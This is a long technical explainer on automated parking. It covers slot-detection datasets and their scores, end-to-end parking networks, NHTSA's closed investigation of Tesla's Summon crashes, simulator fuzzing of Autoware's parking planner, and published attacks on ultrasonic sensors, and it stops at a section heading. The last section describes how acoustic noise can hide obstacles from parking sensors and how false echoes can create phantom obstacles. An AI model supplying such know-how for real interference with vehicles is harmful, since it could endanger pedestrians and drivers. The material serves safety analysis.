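$$\sqrt{6^2 - (4.8 - 1.8)^2} - 3.6 \approx 1.6 \text{ metres}$$

The gap therefore has to be at least 6 metres long, even if the car starts with its rear bumper touching the car behind. In a shorter gap, the car has to move back and forth. The planner in *Continuous-Curvature Target Tree Algorithm for Path Planning in Complex Parking Environments* (2022) adds pairs of backward and forward arcs until the car can get out.

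Where an arc to the right meets an arc to the left, the steering would have to switch instantly from full right to full left. A real car either stops there to turn its wheels or follows a clothoid, a curve whose sharpness changes gradually.

Ultrasonic sensors have limits that better geometry can't remove. According to *FisheyeMultiNet* (2019), they often miss the corners of other cars because the echo doesn't return as expected, so the system may have to measure again and make extra moves. They also can't detect painted lines, so they have nothing to measure in an empty car park, and they can't handle angled spaces on their own.

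### The view from above

Cameras fill this gap. The car in *Trained Trajectory based Automated Parking System using Visual SLAM* (2020) has 12 ultrasonic sensors and four fisheye cameras. Each camera covers 190 degrees, and together they cover the car's entire surroundings. Software corrects the lens distortion and joins the four images into a single view from above.

The simplest way to produce this view is to assume that every pixel shows flat ground. The direction of a pixel and the height of the camera then determine where on the ground that point lies. If the camera is at height $h$, a point at height $z$ and distance $d$ appears at the distance

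$$d' = \frac{d\,h}{h - z}$$

Painted lines are on the ground ($z = 0$), so they appear in the right place. If the camera is 1 metre above the ground, a bumper half a metre up and 2 metres away appears to be 4 metres away. The picture is therefore good for finding markings but poor for judging how close an obstacle is.

### Finding the corners of a slot

*Advancing Real-World Parking Slot Detection with Large-Scale Dataset and Semi-Supervised Baseline* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced CRPS-D, the largest public collection of such pictures at the time. It contains 35,739 images with 142,081 slots from open car parks, garages and streets, by day and night, in sun and rain. The earlier standard dataset, ps2.0, has about a third as many images and only 11,644 slots. No location appears in both the training and test sets of CRPS-D, so a network could not score well by memorising a car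 park.

Each image covers 10 by 10 metres with 512 by 512 pixels, so a pixel is about 2 cm wide. The network divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid and produces nine numbers for each cell. One is the confidence that the cell contains a marking point, the corner where two painted lines meet. Two give the point's position, and four give the directions of the lines. The last two describe the point's shape and whether the slot is perpendicular or slanted. Ordinary code then looks for pairs of points that could form the entrance line of a slot.

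Labelling every corner by hand is slow, and people make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained with labels on only some of the images. They used two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student learns from the labelled images in the usual way, while the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, which makes its answers steadier. On unlabelled images, the student learns to agree with the teacher by minimising

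$$\sum_i \left( \left|C_i^S - C_i^T\right| + m_i \, C_i^T \left\| q_i^S - q_i^T \right\| \right)$$

where $C_i$ is the confidence for cell $i$, $q_i$ stands for the other eight numbers, and $S$ and $T$ mark student and teacher. The mask $m_i$ is 1 if the teacher's confidence is at least 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Without the mask and the weighting by confidence, the student would also copy the teacher's guesses about cells that contain no corner.

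The training program also disturbs the student's internal values and trains it to give the same answer anyway. The program uses the gradient to find the disturbance that changes the output most, much as an attacker does to make an adversarial example. This may make the network a little harder to fool, but the team measured only its accuracy on ordinary images.

They report average precision, which combines precision (the share of reported slots that are real) and recall (the share of real slots that the network reports). A network that finds every slot and reports no false ones scores 100%.

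| Labelled images | Trained on these alone | With the other images added, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,242 | 52.7% | 71.7% |
| 2,484 | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| 3,726 | 70.3% | 81.0% |
| 7,452 | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| 14,901 | 83.2% | 86.5% |
| 29,803 | 87.2% | – |

With 2,484 labels, the student-teacher method scores higher than ordinary training does with three times as many. Its advantage shrinks as the number of labels grows, and the best score in the table comes from labelling all the data.

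The network with that best score reaches 98.6% on ps2.0 when trained in the ordinary way with all the labels. Like the German sign benchmark of 2011, ps2.0 had become too easy for results on it to show how well a system would do elsewhere.

### Where slot detection fails

With 2,484 labels, the scores in different scenes were as follows:

| Scene | Test images | Labelled images alone | With unlabelled images |
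|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor, low light | 545 | 74.2% | 86.7% |
| Indoor, bright light | 786 | 70.0% | 84.8% |
| Outdoor, shadow | 1,389 | 69.2% | 81.1% |
| Outdoor, daylight | 1,703 | 68.1% | 79.0% |
| Slanted slots | 802 | 61.6% | 76.8% |
| Damaged markings | 302 | 58.9% | 71.8% |
| Outdoor, rain | 323 | 56.1% | 71.1% |
| Outdoor, night | 86 | 38.4% | 63.5% |

The network scored 7 or 8 points lower with worn lines or in rain than in ordinary daylight. Rain lowers the contrast and leaves reflections on the ground. In garages, the network sometimes mistakes reflections on the floor for painted lines and reports slots that don't exist. Someone might be able to cause the same error deliberately with a few strips of white tape, though the team did not test that.

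Shadows seem to do little harm in this dataset, since the score in shadow is 2 points above the score in outdoor daylight, which is the fairer comparison. Zhang and colleagues list shadow among the causes of failure because its score is 5.6 points below the one for dim garages. The night score is the lowest, but it comes from only 86 images. Night scenes are about as rare in the training data, so the low score may be due to a lack of training examples as well as poor light.

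None of the eight scenes covers slopes. ("Slanted" refers to slots at an angle to the lane.) Slopes could cause errors because the formula assumes flat ground. If a ramp rising at 5% begins right beside the car, a line 4 metres away is 20 cm higher than the software assumes, and with the camera at a height of 1 metre, the line appears to be 5 metres away. An evenly sloping car park doesn't cause this error, because the ground is still flat relative to the car.

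The scores also apply to single images. A car that drives along a row of slots photographs each one many times, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using video to improve detection. Video would help more with a passing reflection than with a worn line. Their network handles 20 images a second on a processor built for cars, so a car moving at 5 km/h would analyze a new image every 7 cm.

### Checking that the slot is free

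The network finds both empty and occupied slots, so another system has to check for obstacles. In many cars, the ultrasonic sensors help do this. A second network can also use camera images to estimate which parts of the surroundings are occupied.

*ParkingWorld* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines camera images into a view from above using a common method called Lift-Splat-Shoot, which doesn't assume that every pixel shows the ground. For each small area of an image, the network estimates how likely various distances are. For example, it might give a patch of a grey bumper a probability of 10% for 2 metres, 70% for 3 metres and 20% for 4 metres. The software then spreads the information from that patch over those three points along the line of sight, in those proportions. It does this for all four cameras and adds the results together on a grid seen from above. Further layers turn the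 grid into a map of occupied space, a map of slots, and the position of the chosen slot.

The distances in this map are estimates learned from examples, whereas an ultrasonic sensor measures distance directly. The map may omit things that the training labels left out. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *E2E Parking Dataset*, trained a network with only three labels, "vehicle", "target slot" and "background". Streetlights had no label of their own, and the car sometimes drove into one.

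Some objects are difficult for any sensor. *Automatic Parking Systems*, a guide for car buyers updated in July 2026, lists low posts, kerbs, chains, overhanging loads and moving children.

### Planning the path and correcting it

Once the car has found a free slot and mapped the obstacles, it can plan a path with conventional software. A common algorithm, Hybrid A\*, tries short forward and backward arcs that the car could drive. It discards any on which part of the car would touch an obstacle and continues from the most promising of the rest until a path reaches the slot.

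The car never follows the plan exactly, because tyres slip and the steering reacts late. The controller keeps comparing the car's position with the planned one and correcting the difference. On the real car Yu and colleagues used, the planned path changed once a second and the controller sent new commands 50 times a second. At 5 km/h the car moves 1.4 metres between new paths but less than 3 cm between commands.

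Once the car is in the slot, the system has to keep it there, which can be difficult. One of the learned systems described below sometimes parked correctly and then kept alternating between the accelerator and the brake.

### How much two degrees matter

A car can get every step roughly right and still park badly. Suppose a 5-metre car reverses into a perpendicular slot and its rear ends up in the right place, but the car points 2 degrees to one side. The front is then off by

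$$5 \times \sin 2^\circ \approx 0.17 \text{ metres}$$

If slots are 2.5 metres wide and cars are 1.8 metres wide and centred, the gap to the next car is 70 cm. The error reduces it to 53 cm at the front and about 60 cm at the driver's door, which is 3 metres from the rear. That's acceptable by itself, but if the whole car is also 17 cm too far to that side, only 43 cm remain at the door. Heimberger and colleagues give room to open the door as one reason parking needs high accuracy.

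The two corners of this slot's entrance are 2.5 metres apart, so if the network places one only 9 cm too far forward, the entrance line tilts by 2 degrees. In Zhang and colleagues' images, 9 cm is between four and five pixels. Their scoring accepts a corner up to 8.53 pixels off, or nearly 17 cm, as long as the angle is also close enough. The measured position of a slot that counts as correctly detected may therefore still be too inaccurate for parking. The car can correct the error as it gets closer if it measures the slot again during the manoeuvre.

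### From the cameras straight to the pedals

An end-to-end network replaces the separate steps of slot detection, mapping, planning and control. Researchers test most of these networks in CARLA, a free driving simulator. One of the first for parking was E2E Parking, which Yang and colleagues presented in 2024. It receives images from four cameras, the car's speed and acceleration, and the position of the slot the user has chosen. Ten times a second, it outputs the acceleration or braking, the steering angle and the gear for the next 0.4 seconds. It picks these values one at a time from a fixed list, much as a language model picks words.

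The original team did not publish its training data, so Gao and colleagues made their own. One driver parked the simulated car with a game controller, and the network learned to imitate 248 of these drives. Gao and colleagues tested the network on 16 slots it had not trained on, with 24 attempts at each. The car parked successfully in 327 of 384 attempts (85.2%), stopping on average 24 cm from the centre of the slot and 0.34 degrees off in heading.

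The criteria for success are generous. The car may be up to 60 cm too far to one side, 1 metre too far forward or back, and 10 degrees out of line. In a slot 2.5 metres wide, a car 60 cm off-centre would be 25 cm over the line and only 10 cm from its neighbour. The average errors are much smaller than these limits, but the 85.2% success rate doesn't show how often the driver would have had enough room to open the door.

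Small gaps in the training data had large effects. When the team used the original training procedure, the network failed to park in a slot with a streetlight's shadow across it, because no training drive had ended in a shadow. They moved the simulated sun to cast shadows on two training slots and recorded more drives. In the final test, the car parked in the shadowed slot in 75% of attempts and collided in 21%. A streetlight next to the slot contributed to the failures. Lowering the speed limit to 7.5 km/h cut the collision rate across all slots from 9.4% to 2.9%.

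The network also finds the target slot in its own map at each step and uses that position as an input for the next one, so one error can lead to another. In *Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced one failed attempt to park in a slot at the edge of the car park. After 4.5 seconds, the target vanished from the map and reappeared between the slot and the pavement, and the car headed for the wrong place. In another attempt, the target moved outside the car park and the car followed it onto the road.

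Hand-written rules were added that could override the network. They limit the car's speed, brake hard at the target position, get a stalled car moving, and make the car stop and reverse at the edge of the car park. With these rules, the unchanged network succeeded in 375 of 384 attempts (97.7%).

| Result | Network alone | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Parked in the chosen slot | 327 | 375 |
| Inaccurate, or in the wrong slot | 3 | 2 |
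| Collided | 11 | 4 |
| Left the car park | 14 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 29 | 3 |

The improvement is large, but Gao and colleagues wrote the rules after watching the network fail in this same car park. The boundary rule contains the coordinates of the car park's edge, and the simulator gives the car its exact position. A real car would have to estimate its position, and the rule would need new coordinates for each new car park.

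Other teams use a path planner instead of a human driver to produce the training drives. *ParkingScenes* (2026) and *End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention* (2025) both use Hybrid A\*. In the second paper, the planner also had a perfect map from the simulator. The network therefore learns to imitate the conventional software it is meant to replace, using only camera images.

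Yu and colleagues compared a learned driver with a conventional planner in a photorealistic simulator built from scans of real car parks, and then on a real car, a Changan CS55. Their network learned by trial and error. When it failed, the simulator rewound, a person helped it complete the manoeuvre, and the network learned from both attempts. In the simulator, each trial began within 9 metres of the slot with the car facing in a random direction, which is harder than the usual approach along a lane.

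| Method | Success in 200 simulated trials | Collisions | Success in 20 real trials | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reeds-Shepp curves (arcs and straight lines) | 31% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Hybrid A\* | 55.5% | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| ParkingE2E, an earlier network | 34% | 46.5% | 30% | 45% |
| ParkingWorld | 88% | 4% | 80% | 5% |

ParkingWorld parked far more often than the planners, but the planners never hit anything, because the car doesn't park when they fail to find a path in time. That is a nuisance for the driver, while a collision may injure somebody. Twenty real trials are also very few, and 16 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 56% and 94%.

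ParkingE2E had a success rate of 87.8% in its own tests in four real garages but 30% here, which shows how much the rate depends on the starting positions and the car park. *DriftParking* (2026) claims that no earlier end-to-end method had combined an accurate final position, a path the car can drive from start to finish, and tests on a real vehicle. None of these results come from cars on sale, and Gao and colleagues' training drives include only stationary obstacles and midday sun.

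### Parking with cameras alone

Most carmakers still use ultrasonic sensors. *An Overview of Autonomous Parking Systems* (Olmos Medina, Maradey Lázaro et al., 2025) describes them as prevalent for short distances, and *Automatic Parking Systems* gives cameras plus ultrasonic sensors as the common combination. Tesla, the best-known exception, announced in October 2022 that it would stop fitting them, starting with the Model 3 and Model Y, and would estimate distances from its cameras with an occupancy network. The replacement software wasn't ready, so the first cars built without the sensors could not park themselves for a time.

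Without ultrasonic sensors, the car depends on learned perception to judge distance as well as to recognise lines. Suppose a network misses a post on one approach in 1,000 and the ultrasonic sensors miss it on one in 50. If the errors are independent and either system can stop the car, both miss the post on only one approach in 50,000, compared with one in 1,000 for the network alone. These figures are invented, and the real benefit is probably smaller because both systems have trouble detecting some of the same obstacles, such as a thin chain.

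The same reasoning applies to attacks. If a car has both cameras and ultrasonic sensors, someone who hides an obstacle from the cameras must also keep the sensors from detecting its echo. But a car without ultrasonic sensors can't react to a false echo, whether it comes from an attacker or a reflective wall.

A second sensor helps only if the software lets its reading override the first. Olmos Medina and colleagues treat how a system should respond when one sensor detects an object and another does not as an open problem. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian had other sensors too, but they didn't prevent the mistake. In parking, stopping whenever either sensor reports an obstacle is a reasonable rule, since an unnecessary stop at 5 km/h does little harm. But drivers will tolerate only so many of these stops, and a carmaker that wants fewer has to let one sensor's reading sometimes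 override the other's.

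## When automated parking fails: Tesla's Summon and simulated tests

Tesla's Summon feature moves a parked car to its owner with nobody inside. An earlier version, Smart Summon, effectively stopped working when Tesla removed radar and ultrasonic sensors from its cars, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Driverless Parking Tech Investigated for Safety Concerns*. Its replacement, Actually Smart Summon, relies on cameras. The owner holds down a button in a phone app to make the car drive out of its space to them or another chosen point, and the car stops when they let go.

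NHTSA spent nearly 15 months investigating crashes during Summon sessions. Its file shows how the feature fails in ordinary use. A simulation study published in the same period found faults in parking software even when the software had perfect information about its surroundings. None of these failures was caused by an attack, so working out what an attacker could learn from them takes some care.

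### From 16 reports to 159

NHTSA opened the investigation, PE24033, on 6 January 2025. It covered an estimated 2,585,000 Tesla Model S, X, 3 and Y vehicles from model years 2016 to 2025 equipped with Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's package of Level 2 driver assistance. Fortune (2025) reported that NHTSA left out the Cybertruck because Tesla had not yet enabled the feature on it.

NHTSA had little evidence at the start. Its *ODI Resume* (2025), the summary that opens the file, lists 16 crashes, but 12 involved the older Smart Summon. The other four were described in one owner's complaint and three media reports, and in each the car failed to detect a post or a parked vehicle. NHTSA also knew of several users who had too little time to prevent a crash by releasing the button.

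Tesla had reported no Summon crashes under the Standing General Order, which requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 systems. This may be because the order applies to publicly accessible roads, while Tesla intends Summon for car parks and private property.

Ten days after opening the case, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025), which defines the alleged defect in three parts: the car may not detect its surroundings or respond to them properly, the user may not have enough awareness or time to react, and the app may malfunction or lose its connection. For each crash, NHTSA asked for the car's speed at impact and when the user released the button.

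The answers changed the picture considerably. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the summary that closes the file, gives these totals after removing duplicates:

| Source | Incidents | Crashes among them |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to NHTSA | 17 | 15 |
| Reports from Tesla | 142 | 82 |
| Total | 159 | 97 |

Nobody was injured. Without Tesla's records, NHTSA would have known about only one incident in nine. The total excludes most of the complaints about the older feature, so it isn't simply the original 16 cases plus newer ones. Only two of the 13 complaints in NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) appear in its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026).

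### How rare is rare?

NHTSA puts the number of Summon sessions in the "millions" and the share that led to an incident at "a fraction of 1%". It publishes no exact number of sessions. A report on the CarComplaints website, *Tesla 'Actually Smart Summon' Crash Investigation Closed*, turned this into "only 1%", which can't be right. If 159 incidents were 1% of all sessions, there would have been just 15,900 sessions. With two million, the lowest number that "millions" allows, the rate is

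$$\frac{159}{2{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.008\%$$

or one incident in about 12,600 sessions and one crash in about 20,600. Somebody who used Summon twice a day would then have a crash about once every 28 years. The true rate could be lower, because there may have been many more sessions, or higher, because some owners probably never reported a scraped bumper.

Summon sessions are also short, so a crash rate per session looks better than one per kilometre. If the average session covered 50 metres, which is only an assumption, two million sessions would total 100,000 km, with a crash about every 1,000 km. Tesla gave NHTSA the real distances but asked it to keep them confidential.

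That request is in Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a letter of 28 February that also covers the number and duration of sessions. Tesla argued that competitors would benefit from the data and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. In March, Tesla asked for the same treatment for its investigations of incidents and its own assessment of the alleged defect. A third letter, in April, covered the feature's design, testing and safeguards. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE24033-01* (2025) records that Tesla also objected to the breadth of the agency's request for Tesla's tests and analyses. Tesla expected much of that material to concern work that never reached the released product.

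### Too close to stop

In almost all the incidents, the car moved off near something that neither it nor the user had fully detected, for example while reversing close to an obstacle or a kerb. This typically happened early in a session. The app did not show these users everything around the car, so they couldn't tell that a collision was imminent. The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), a Reuters report, adds garage doors to this list.

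Even an attentive user can do little at such short range. Suppose the car accelerates gently from rest at 0.5 m/s², and that the user's reaction and the phone connection together take 1.5 seconds. Before the brakes respond, the car travels

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times 1.5^2 \approx 0.56 \text{ metres}$$

The car would hit a bollard half a metre behind its bumper even if the user decided to stop as soon as it began to move. These figures are invented, but they show why releasing a button is a poor safeguard at the start of a session. The car has to detect a nearby obstacle by itself, even though a person is supposed to supervise a Level 2 feature.

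It is unclear from these incidents whether ultrasonic sensors would have helped. The investigation included cars built both before and after Tesla dropped the sensors, and NHTSA's summary does not compare the two groups. Ultrasonic sensors can also have difficulty detecting low posts.

### Snow on the cameras

In two crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras. Each time, Summon did not detect the blockage, kept driving through a snowy car park and hit an unoccupied parked vehicle. Both users could have seen the blockage in the app's live video, but neither told the car to stop.

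An obstacle-detection network may give the same output for an empty space as for a lens covered in snow. The car therefore needs a separate check for a blocked lens. This check could look for too little detail in the image, or for an area that stays the same while the car moves. Partial blockage is harder to detect because the rest of the image looks normal. A clear view of fresh snow may also contain so little detail that it resembles a blocked lens.

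Such a check can miss a real blockage (a false negative) or stop the car when its cameras are clear (a false positive). Suppose snow blocks a camera in 50 of 10,000 winter sessions, and the check catches 90% of blockages but wrongly rejects 1% of clear views. It would stop 45 of the sessions with a blocked camera and miss 5, but it would also stop about 100 sessions with clear cameras. A stricter setting would miss fewer blockages but cause more unnecessary stops.

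A car that stops whenever its view gets worse causes little trouble in a car park, but it can't do that on a motorway. Tesla can therefore use a stricter check for Summon than for ordinary driving.

Tesla seems to have worked on the problem before NHTSA did. EV Inventory's *Tesla 2024.33 Release Notes*, an unofficial and reworded copy, lists an improvement to how Summon aborts when a camera is blocked. If the copy is accurate, that improvement wasn't enough to handle the snow in these two crashes.

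### Six software updates

Tesla sent six updates over the air to the affected cars and installed them in newly built ones. The first two came nine days after the investigation opened and a day before NHTSA sent its questions.

| Date | What changed | Failure addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 (two updates) | Better detection of blocked cameras | Driving on with snow on the cameras |
| 20 January 2025 | Additional requirements for camera visibility | Blockages from snow or condensation that the check missed |
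| 30 January 2025 | Additional requirements for camera visibility | As above |
| 6 February 2025 | A more detailed occupancy network | Failing to yield to a moving gate |
| 20 November 2025 | Object detections from a separate neural network | Further improvement; NHTSA names no particular failure |

The February update followed an incident in which a car hit a gate arm that was blocking the exit lane of a garage. The car did not yield, and the user did not stop it. An occupancy network only has to register that a space is filled, so it can in principle detect a gate arm without having been trained to identify one. The separate object detector added in November could detect things that the occupancy network misses.

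Two networks can only partly replace two kinds of sensor. If both networks use images from the same camera, a covered lens deprives both of the same information, so the blockage check is still necessary however good the networks are.

NHTSA's public closing summary doesn't show how well any of the updates worked. The agency had asked Tesla for the expected and actual reductions in the crash rate from each change, but the summary gives neither figure. The number of incidents per session before and after each update would have shown their effect.

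### What closing the case means

NHTSA closed the investigation on 3 April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor. It knew of no crash that involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a car needing a tow. The agency said that closing the case did not mean it had found the cars free of safety defects, and it reserved the right to act again.

The decision therefore reflected NHTSA's priorities. PE24033 was a preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA did not certify that Summon now detects bollards, gates or snow reliably. The absence of injuries is reassuring, but 97 crashes is a small sample. Even if one such crash in 33 injured somebody, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no injuries in 97.

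NHTSA is still examining a related question in ordinary driving. In March 2026, it moved another investigation of FSD to a more advanced stage, an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the agency is looking at whether Tesla's software recognises when glare, dust or other airborne obstructions reduce what the cameras can see, and whether it warns the driver properly. Reuters linked the move to nine crashes, one of them fatal.

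### Searching for failures in a simulator

NHTSA had to wait for owners and Tesla to report failures. In a simulator, researchers can look for failures deliberately by fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs and recording which ones make it fail. In *APSFuzz*, Bu, Dai and colleagues (2025) applied fuzzing to automated parking, which as far as they knew had not been done before.

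The tests in the CARLA simulator covered one system, the parking module of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. They did not include software from Tesla or any other carmaker.

A test scenario contains the car under test and other vehicles, pedestrians and barriers. Each vehicle can park, leave a space or stand still, and the program can change its starting point, destination, top speed and other settings. If the program chose all of these at random, most of the vehicles would never come near the car under test. Lane markings make it fairly easy to predict where two cars will meet on a road, but a car park has no such lanes.

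Bu and colleagues solved this by using the previous run. Autoware tends to plan a similar path when the scene stays the same, so the program records the path and then tries up to ten times to find a route for another vehicle that crosses it. For a pedestrian, it picks a random point on the recorded path and plots a straight walking route through it. During the next run, it adjusts the other vehicle's speed so that the two vehicles reach the crossing point at about the same time. The other vehicle stops and waits if an obstacle is in its way.

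The program counts four kinds of failure: the car collides with something, gets stuck (no driving decision for 50 seconds), exceeds the 120-second limit for the whole task, or finishes more than 15 degrees out of line with the space.

To avoid finding the same fault again and again, the program gives each saved scenario $s$ an "energy" and prefers scenarios with a high value when it chooses what to alter next:

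$$E(s) = SF(s) \times D_{\text{avg}}(s)$$

$D_{\text{avg}}$ measures the average difference between the car's path in this scenario and its paths in the other saved scenarios. $SF$ starts at 5 and falls by 1 whenever an altered version reveals no new failure. A scenario with an average difference of 200 therefore starts with an energy of 1,000, which drops to 600 after two fruitless attempts. The search moves on to other scenarios without immediately giving up on an unusual one.

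On six maps, the program found 74 distinct failures:

| Type of space | Collision | Stuck | Out of time | Badly aligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 1 | 12 | 12 | 5 | 30 |
| Angled | 4 | 11 | 2 | 7 | 24 |
| Perpendicular | 3 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| All | 8 | 32 | 19 | 15 | 74 |

The first failure took 13.5 minutes to find on average, or about four scenarios at 3.35 minutes each. Because the program was designed to provoke failures, the 74 failures do not measure how often automated parking fails in everyday use.

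How much of this was due to the search? When the team placed the other vehicles and pedestrians without making their routes cross the car's path, the program found only 11 failures, none of them a collision. Without the speed adjustment it found 43, and with random selection of scenarios it found 40. The paper describes the first difference as an 85% increase, but going from 11 to 74 is an increase of nearly sevenfold. (85% is the share of failures that disappears without the crossing routes.)

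### Five faults in the planner

After examining the failures by hand, Bu and colleagues traced them to five causes, all of which they assign to planning:

| Cause | Developers' response |
|---|---|
| A small deviation from the planned path can lead to a collision | Not yet confirmed |
| The software draws overly cautious boundaries around obstacles | Confirmed, not yet fixed |
| A faulty arrival check ends the manoeuvre too early | Confirmed, not yet fixed |
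| The path search causes constant replanning | Confirmed and fixed |
| The software misjudges what other vehicles intend to do | Not yet confirmed |

The fault the developers fixed was in how Autoware used Hybrid A\*, the path-search algorithm described in the previous section. The software scored possible paths by their length and by how much reversing they involved, but not by their distance from obstacles, so it could choose a path that only just cleared another vehicle. If that vehicle crept forward at 0.02 m/s, it soon blocked the path. The car then stopped and planned a new path, which was blocked in turn. The other vehicle would move only 2.4 metres in the two minutes allowed for parking, but that was enough to stop the car from finishing.

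The causes are all in planning, partly because the test setup excluded most other kinds. Autoware had trouble detecting pedestrians and locating itself in CARLA, so the researchers gave it the correct positions of everything directly from the simulator, and any fault in perception would have gone unnoticed. The researchers also tested no ramps, irregular car parks or physical cars, but the developers confirmed three of the causes, which is good evidence that those three faults are real.

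APSFuzz complements the Summon file. Better cameras or a better obstacle-detection network would not have prevented any of the 74 failures, because the software already had correct information about its surroundings.

### What accidents tell an attacker

A crash involving a real car shows that an error can get past the car's safeguards and cause a collision. In the two snow crashes, neither the blockage check nor the rest of the driving software caught the bad images, and a person with a live view of the problem did not intervene. Laboratory attacks often lack such evidence, and most of the sign attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars had no effect.

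But NHTSA reports how many crashes involved blocked cameras, while an attacker would want to know how often a blocked camera leads to a crash. Two crashes would be a rate of one in 10,000 if Summon ran 20,000 times with snow on its forward cameras, but one in 10 if it ran only 20 times in that condition. NHTSA has published nothing that distinguishes these cases.

The low overall rate is no protection either, since an attacker can choose the conditions. In the APSFuzz tests, Bu and colleagues kept the parking software the same and changed only how they selected the movements around it, and failures rose from 11 to 74. But they were working with open-source code and could repeat the experiment as often as they liked. An attacker targeting a closed commercial system would have to hope that it shared a fault found elsewhere.

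A fix for an accidental fault may or may not work when someone causes the fault deliberately. The correction to Autoware's path search should help whether the creeping vehicle is there by chance or on purpose. Tesla tuned its camera check for snow and condensation, but the check could still miss tape or a bright light aimed at the lens.

Accident records are also unlikely to reveal some attacks. NHTSA's file consists mostly of minor impacts, since a car that fails to move causes no damage to claim for. In 51 of the 74 failures in APSFuzz, the car got stuck or ran out of time. An attack that kept cars from parking or leaving would cause the same kind of failure, and owners would probably blame unreliable software.

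## Attacks on the sensors: light for cameras, false echoes for ultrasound

Light and sound can corrupt a sensor's measurement before any network receives it, whereas a sticker on a sign leaves the camera's measurement correct and exploits how the network interprets it. A parking car that refuses to move may therefore have a bug in its planner, or someone may be interfering with its sensors. The attacker needs to know how the sensor works, not the network's weights, and sensors of one type all work in much the same way. Retraining the network helps only partly, because no network can recover an obstacle that the sensor did not record.

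### Distance from an echo

Yan, Xu and Liu, in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, a study from the 2016 hacker conference DEF CON, were by their own account the first to test such attacks on the ultrasonic sensors of real cars. These sensors time the first echo of an ultrasonic pulse, which travels to the obstacle and back, so the distance is

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\, c\, t$$

where $t$ is the time until the echo arrives and $c$ is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second at 20 °C. An obstacle at 1 metre returns the sound after 2/343 of a second, or about 5.8 milliseconds. At 2 metres, the furthest that Yan and colleagues expect a parking sensor to measure, it takes 11.7 milliseconds.

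An ultrasonic sensor can't register echoes for roughly the first millisecond after it sends a pulse, because the membrane that sends the pulse is still vibrating. Sound travels about 34 cm in that time, so the sensor misses the first echo from anything closer than about 17 cm, even when nobody is attacking it.

The sensor uses only the first echo, so a false echo has an effect only if it arrives before the real one. Suppose the nearest obstacle is 1.5 metres away and its echo takes 8.7 milliseconds to return. If a matching pulse from another source arrives after 2.9 milliseconds, the sensor reports an obstacle at half a metre. A false echo can therefore create a false obstacle or make a real one appear closer, but not further away. In the terms used for signs, this is an appearing attack.

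False pulses are hard for an attacker to time. If a sensor sends a pulse every 100 milliseconds and only echoes in the next 11.7 milliseconds count, a single false pulse sent at a random moment has less than a 12% chance of arriving in that window. Cars also vary the interval between pulses, so the right moment is hard to predict. In most of Yan and colleagues' attempts, the readings jumped at random. Sometimes they swung steadily between near and far, and the display could show an obstacle when nothing was within range.

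Hiding an obstacle takes less precision than creating a false echo, because continuous noise is enough. An ultrasonic sensor registers an echo only if it is louder than a threshold, and many designs raise the threshold when the surroundings are noisy. Suppose the threshold is three times the background noise. With noise at 1 and an echo at 10 (in arbitrary units), the threshold is 3 and the sensor detects the obstacle. If an attacker raises the noise to 5, the threshold rises to 15 and the sensor misses the obstacle.

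The attacker also has a geometric advantage because the noise only has to reach the sensor, while the sensor's pulse has to travel to the obstacle and back. When the distance doubles, sound from a small source falls to a quarter of its intensity, but the echo from a small obstacle falls to a sixteenth.

### Noise against four cars

Yan and colleagues first tried noise on eight sensor models in a laboratory, including a complete parking system with four sensors. Some sensors reported no obstacle. Others, which had a fixed threshold, registered the noise as an echo and reported an obstacle at almost zero distance.

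They then tested cars from Audi, Volkswagen, Ford and Tesla. Each car detected an obstacle in front of its bumper until the noise began. The obstacle then disappeared from the display and no alarm sounded. The researchers could do this to the Tesla, a Model S, from up to 10 metres away.

Yan and colleagues also tested the Model S in its self-parking and Summon modes, and it ignored obstacles and hit them. The attack's range was much shorter in these tests, at 20 cm with a weak noise source and 1 metre with a stronger one. They attribute the difference between those two ranges to power, but they don't explain why the display failed at 10 metres and the moving car only at 1. They also don't report how many times they repeated each test, so the study is good evidence that the attack can cause a collision but doesn't show how reliably it does.

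An obstacle can be hard for ultrasonic sensors to detect even without added noise. Yan and colleagues found that sound-absorbing foam removed most of the echo and easily hid an object or a person. Thick clothing has a similar but weaker effect, so the sensors detect a pedestrian in a fur coat only at a shorter distance.

In the laboratory, noise made some sensors report "zero distance" and others report "nothing there". The first reading makes a parking car stop, which is a nuisance, while the second lets it drive on, as all four cars did. The control software could guard against this by treating loud, lasting noise as a fault and stopping the manoeuvre. But lorries' air brakes and other cars' parking sensors also produce ultrasound, so the car would sometimes stop unnecessarily. Carmakers presumably chose noise suppression to avoid those stops.

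A sensor could guard against false echoes by varying its pulses and accepting only echoes that match the pattern it sent. This would require more complicated sensors, and a longer pulse would increase the minimum distance at which the sensor can detect an echo. It would not protect against plain noise.

These tests are ten years old, and the best-known result does not apply to new Teslas, which no longer have ultrasonic sensors. It may still apply to other makes, since most carmakers have kept the sensors.

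### The cable behind the bumper

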